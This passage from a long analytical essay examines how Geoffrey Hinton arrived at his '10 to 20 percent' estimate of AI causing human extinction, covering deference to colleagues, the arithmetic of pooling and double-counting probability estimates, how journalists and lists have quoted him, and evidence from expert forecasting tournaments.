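Hinton has more reason than most people to trust his own judgment over a majority's. In the 1980s he helped popularise backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and he kept working on these networks while they were out of favour from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. In 2012 he co-wrote the AlexNet paper, which set off the current AI boom. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) introduces an interview from the prize banquet with his remark that everybody else had called neural networks "a ridiculous thing to study". It says he explains in the interview why he is used to being the "only one in the room being right". If he had given full weight to his colleagues' opinion of neural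 networks in 1998, he might have worked on something else.

There are reasons to discount this. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that Hinton was right partly by luck, because he chose neural networks for their likeness to the brain, whereas they probably succeed because of their rich high-dimensional representations (the long lists of numbers that encode what they have learned). A commenter on the post questions this contrast, since the brain's abilities were the reason for imitating it. Selection bias is a bigger problem. Many scientists have held out for decades for ideas that came to nothing, but their stories are rarely told, so stories of vindicated dissenters make stubbornness look wiser than it is.

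He made his best-known failed prediction with similar confidence. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, 董 reports Huang as saying that he loves Hinton but hates his predictions, and that demand for radiologists has grown because AI helps them handle cases faster, so hospitals earn more and want more of them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

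Hinton's radiology forecast resembles his estimate of existential risk more than his faith in neural networks does. That faith was a belief about what a technique could do, while his advice about radiologists also relied on a claim about how institutions would respond, which proved wrong. An estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity likewise depends on whether companies and governments will act in time. This gives Hinton some reason to distrust his own higher figure. Huang overstates the point when he says that "all" of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. A fair test would need a complete list of Hinton's dated forecasts, not just one famous success and one famous failure.

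Hinton doesn't defer on every subject. In June 2026 he told the host of a technology podcast that current AI models are "already conscious", and he didn't soften the claim to accommodate everybody he knows. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* describes him as very much an outlier on this, in his field and among the public.

### Does moderation mislead the public?

Jacob Coxon's resignation made this a public question in September 2026. Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than safety. In a post quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he accused executives of choosing careful words for journalists to "sound sensible" while admitting in private that they are afraid. If he is right, the public has been getting a milder account than colleagues give one another.

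Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the probability above 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His figure appears to be the one that *Newsnight* put to Hinton. 凤凰网 credits it to Coxon, but the press quoted no posts of his that contain a percentage. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

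These endorsements show that the fear is sincere, but they are weaker evidence that anyone had hidden a number. Hubinger's figure is no higher than those Amodei and Hinton had been giving in public for years, and Coxon, who had spent only four months at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, was complaining about phrasing. An executive can say "25 percent" so calmly that listeners miss how serious it is. Hinton, by contrast, uses an alarming tone in public but has moderated his number.

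Listeners who take "10 to 20 percent" to be the result of Hinton's own analysis misunderstand him, though they may still be closer to the truth about AI if his colleagues are right. The mistake matters little to a reader who accepts the argument in *If Anyone Builds It* that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field, since 15 and 55 percent then call for the same action. It matters more to a government weighing costs. A measure that halves the risk removes 7.5 percentage points if the risk is 15 percent and 27.5 if it is 55 percent, so the government could justify almost four times the sacrifice at the higher figure. Hinton could prevent the misunderstanding by repeating the explanation he gave at METR whenever he gives the range.

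### Telling the motives apart

A speaker may moderate a figure for reasons that have little to do with colleagues' judgement. One is intellectual humility, which means allowing for the weakness of one's own reasoning even if nobody else disagrees. The forum user bgarfinkel suggests that when someone first hears of a possible threat to human survival that is hard to analyse, it is reasonable to assign it something like 10 percent. Hinton could have reached his public range that way without consulting anybody, and this would explain why he finds 1 percent silly and why he avoids 50 percent. Another reason is tact, where the speaker keeps the same belief but states a different figure to spare colleagues or avoid looking extreme. A third is commercial interest, where the speaker gives a figure that suits an employer or an investment.

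| Reason for the lower figure | What one would expect to see | What Hinton has done |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | The figure rises when colleagues become more worried | Still gave 10–20% in October 2026, after Hubinger and others had spoken out |
| Intellectual humility | Caution about both extremes, and about other hard questions | Called his range a guess, but said flatly that AI models are conscious |
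| Tact | A higher figure in private than in public | Gave the higher figure to specialists, in a recording that METR made public |
| Commercial interest | The figure changes when a financial stake begins or ends | Gave none while at Google, then about 10% later in 2023 |

None of this is decisive. Hinton may have known for years how worried people at the laboratories were, in which case their public statements gave him no new opinions to defer to. He left Google soon after he says he became alarmed, so it is hard to separate the job change from his change of mind. He also gave the METR answer a year after leaving, so his former employer probably doesn't explain it.

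Commercial interest is especially hard to identify because it can push a stated probability up or down. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, reasoning that a dangerous product sounds powerful. Others would expect a company preparing to sell shares to play the danger down. Coxon told Mills (2026), for *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Huang sells the chips these models run on and has an obvious interest in public calm. He has suggested that some of the alarm is meant to bring in business for cybersecurity firms.

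The most useful evidence about Hinton would be a private record from mid-2024, such as a letter or an anonymous forecast, showing the odds he was prepared to act on. Odds near 15 percent would mean he had changed his mind about the risk, while odds near 55 percent would mean he had changed only what he told the public.

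## How the lowered figure is calculated and what happens when others quote it

Hinton has never published a formula for lowering his estimate from above 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, and he probably didn't use one. A calculation can only illustrate how much weight he would have to give other people's views to reach the lower figure. Suppose his own estimate is exactly 50 percent, the lower bound of what he said at METR, and his colleagues typically say 5 percent, a figure invented for this example.

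### Two ways of averaging

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The most familiar rule is the weighted average:

p = w × own + (1 − w) × colleagues

Here w is the weight a person gives their own estimate. That estimate, 50 percent, is 45 points above the colleagues' figure of 5 percent. A result of 10 percent is 5 points above the colleagues' figure, so w is 5/45, or about 11 percent. For a result of 20 percent, w is 15/45, or about 33 percent.

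If Hinton and his colleagues all count equally, two colleagues at 5 percent bring the average down to 20 percent, eight bring it down to 10, and fifty bring it down to just under 6. Hinton surely knows more than eight people with an opinion about AI, so if they averaged 5 percent, he gave his own view more weight than each of theirs.

The weighted average suits someone who thinks one of two analyses is sound but can't tell which. If Hinton gave his own analysis a one-in-three chance of being sound, and thought the risk was 5 percent otherwise, then 20 percent would be his actual probability.

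The other common rule averages log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale 50 percent is 0, 20 percent is −1.39, 10 percent is −2.20 and 5 percent is −2.94. To reach 10 percent, Hinton would have to move about three quarters of the way from 0 to −2.94, leaving a weight of about 25 percent on his own estimate. To reach 20 percent, he would have to move a little less than halfway, leaving a weight of about 53 percent.

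The published range is therefore consistent with Hinton giving his own analysis a ninth of the weight or slightly more than half. To recover what he thinks the arguments show, a reader would need to know which colleagues he took into account and how he combined their views with his own.

### Which colleagues, and how sure they are

The choice of colleagues matters even more. If Hinton says 50 percent, an optimist says 0.01 percent (roughly where published lists place LeCun), and a pessimist says 99 percent, the plain average with equal weights is about 50 percent and the log-odds average is about 18 percent.

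| Estimates (percent) | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 5, 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 50, 0.01, 99 | 50 | 18 |
| 50, 0.01, 99.999 | 50 | 68 |
| 50, 0.001, 99 | 50 | 9 |
| 50, 1, 99 | 50 | 50 |

The third row uses 99.999 percent, the confidence that Hinton reportedly ascribed to Yudkowsky at METR and that the *If Anyone Builds It* site disputes. Changing the pessimist's figure by less than one percentage point nearly quadruples the log-odds average, because each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds. The plain average barely changes, but it is too insensitive to differences between small probabilities. An optimist at 1 percent and an optimist at 0.001 percent affect it almost equally, although the second thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller.

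Hinton suggested limits in the 2025 CBS interview quoted in Fortune. He said the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99, and that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that", though LeCun does not. If one raises the optimist's figure to 1 percent to fit Hinton's limits, the log-odds average rises from 18 to 50 percent, and neither rule then gives an average as low as 10 or 20 percent for these three people.

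People who pool estimates professionally also have to make such choices. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens of reference classes, groups of past events that might indicate how risky AI is, and summarised them partly with a weighted average. Freitas-Groff gave some classes less weight based on intuition and replaced any estimate of 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. The log-odds rule needs an adjustment like this because a single estimate of exactly zero makes the whole average zero.

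Whether the colleagues worked independently also matters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) retells an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Ten advisers each tell President Obama that a raid on Osama bin Laden has a 70 percent chance of success. If they are clones with the same information, ten answers give him no more information than one, but if each knows something different, he should be more confident than any of them. Tetlock found that moving pooled forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent, which he calls extremizing, made them more accurate in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

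For extinction, it isn't even clear whether the combined estimate should be higher or lower than the individual ones. Suppose two colleagues have separate evidence and both arrive at 5 percent. If both started from 50 percent, each found strong evidence against extinction, and combining it gives about 0.3 percent. If both started from 1 percent, each found evidence for extinction, and combining it gives about 22 percent. To know which way to adjust, Hinton would have to know how his colleagues reached their figures, and few of them have explained it.

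### Double counting

An adjusted estimate also distorts averages that other people calculate from it. If three researchers' own estimates are 50, 5 and 5 percent, their average is 20 percent. But if the first defers to the other two and publishes 15 percent, while they still publish 5, a journalist who averages the published figures gets about 8 percent.

This is double counting, which means giving an opinion extra weight because it is also included in someone else's adjusted estimate. The journalist counts the two optimists' views once under their own names and again as part of the first researcher's 15 percent. The error can then spread to other people's estimates. If a fourth researcher whose own estimate is 50 percent moves halfway to the published average, the result is 29 percent, instead of the 35 percent that the average of the original estimates would have given.

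Deference biases the average only when people at one end of the range moderate their figures more than people at the other. If all three researchers move halfway to the group average of 20, they publish 35, 12.5 and 12.5. The group then appears to agree more than it does, but the average is still 20, because the first researcher's fall of 15 points cancels the two rises of 7.5. If only one of the optimists had moved, rising to 12.5, the average would have gone up to 22.5.

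Hinton's adjustment probably biases lists of expert estimates toward optimism, because he lowered his figure while LeCun, whom he had urged to give other experts more weight, has not publicly raised his. But one person can't distort a long list by much. In a list of twenty people, replacing 55 percent with 15 lowers the average by two percentage points and may not change the median. The distortion becomes serious only if many worried researchers do what Hinton did without saying so, and there is no other clear case on the public record.

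A post on Astral Codex Ten recommends that people generally act on the estimate that takes other views into account, but keep their own estimate intact so that others don't "double-update" on it. This implies that a list of people's own estimates should use Hinton's figure of above 50 percent.

### How others have quoted Hinton

Elon Musk gave the best-known endorsement of Hinton's range at the Abundance Summit in March 2024, three months before the METR recording. He said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he "probably agree[d] with Geoff Hinton" that it was "10% or 20%". TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported the remark and gave Hinton's own figure as 10 percent within 20 years.

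In October, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported an interview at an investment summit in Riyadh. Its headline attributes the number to Musk, as the chance that AI "goes bad". Musk had already cited Hinton for the same range when Hinton told CBS in April 2025 that he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk".

Readers who see both remarks may think Hinton and Musk reached the same answer independently, which is possible. "Happening to agree" suggests a coincidence, and Musk had worried about AI long before 2024. But if Musk was relying on Hinton's authority, and Hinton's range already reflects the views of everybody he knows, Musk's endorsement adds very little. Axios nevertheless listed the two men's figures side by side in September 2026, as separate examples of the many influential people who have given such odds.

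News reports usually give Hinton's lower range without explaining how he arrived at it. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented it as a sign that he had become more worried. Axios also gave only the 10 to 20 percent. Both articles quote him accurately, since he gives that figure in interviews. A reporter who had never seen a long recording on a small nonprofit's channel had no reason to look for a different one.

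Lists of p(doom) values vary more. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, reports in its *List of p(doom) values* that Hinton recently called good outcomes for humanity "Kinda 50-50" and had earlier mentioned 10 percent. Neither figure quite matches what he said at METR. At least one other public list prints both METR figures and labels the lower one as including other people's views.

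The website for *If Anyone Builds It* made the opposite selection. It ends its quotation at "more than 50 percent", just before Hinton turns to the lower figure. The site introduces the quotations as scientists' "personal estimates", which is accurate for Hinton, and a collection of separate opinions should contain each person's own estimate. But readers will naturally take the figure for Hinton's settled view, which it was not under the belief reading of the METR answer. The omission also helps the book's case.

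### Whether experts move when they see each other's estimates

If most experts adjusted toward one another as Hinton says he does, their figures should converge when they compare them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested this from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

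*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the opening stages. Specialists and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with others in their own group, and could then revise them. The two groups also debated each other, and the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuading people. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3 percent for specialists and 0.38 percent for superforecasters.

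The midpoint between those two AI figures is about 1.7 percent by the plain average and 1.1 percent by log-odds. Neither group moved to either midpoint. According to the announcement, "few minds were changed", and Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, call the convergence minimal.

Some of this stubbornness may come from the format. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting a week or more for replies, reading hasty notes, and being on teams of a dozen mostly anonymous people. About half the specialists dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters. On Astral Codex Ten, one participant said they had been wrongly counted as a superforecaster. A biology specialist there said they had little to contribute on the AI questions and "just went with what everyone else was predicting". People may defer readily on most subjects but hardly at all on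 the one they know best, which would make Hinton's answer even more unusual.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They find it puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were trying to confirm their existing views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Someone with that bias who sincerely tried to defer to others would lower their figure too little, because they would be moving toward an overestimate of the average. Hinton did not mention any count of his colleagues' estimates at METR.

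In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

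| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The worried group's fall of five points doesn't clearly reflect deference, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their figures said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Giving the two groups' final estimates equal weight produces 10 percent with a plain average and less than 2 percent when averaging their log-odds.

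Both sides did expect to defer in future. When the institute looked for events by 2030 that would change participants' minds, one of the most informative was whether their peers had changed theirs. The researchers thought the more likely reason was that a trusted person's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. This kind of deference is sensible, and it differs from Hinton's. LeCun has been unworried for years, so Hinton learns nothing new from his opinion today, though he would learn a good deal if LeCun suddenly became worried.

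People rarely switch sides outright in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. People's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how much long-run risk they saw, so nobody can yet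 use it to decide whom to defer to or how to weight a pooled estimate of catastrophe. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though no more accurate than simply extending existing trends. This supports Hinton's habit of listening to others, but only on questions that will be answered within a few years.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, March 2026) found larger shifts among people new to the subject. It surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent, assuming that nobody impedes AI development. Among those who had known little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimates and none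 lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, one of the researchers was promoting the book, and the experts were presumably few. Attendees were responding to arguments as well as to other people's opinions, so the survey can't separate persuasion from deference.
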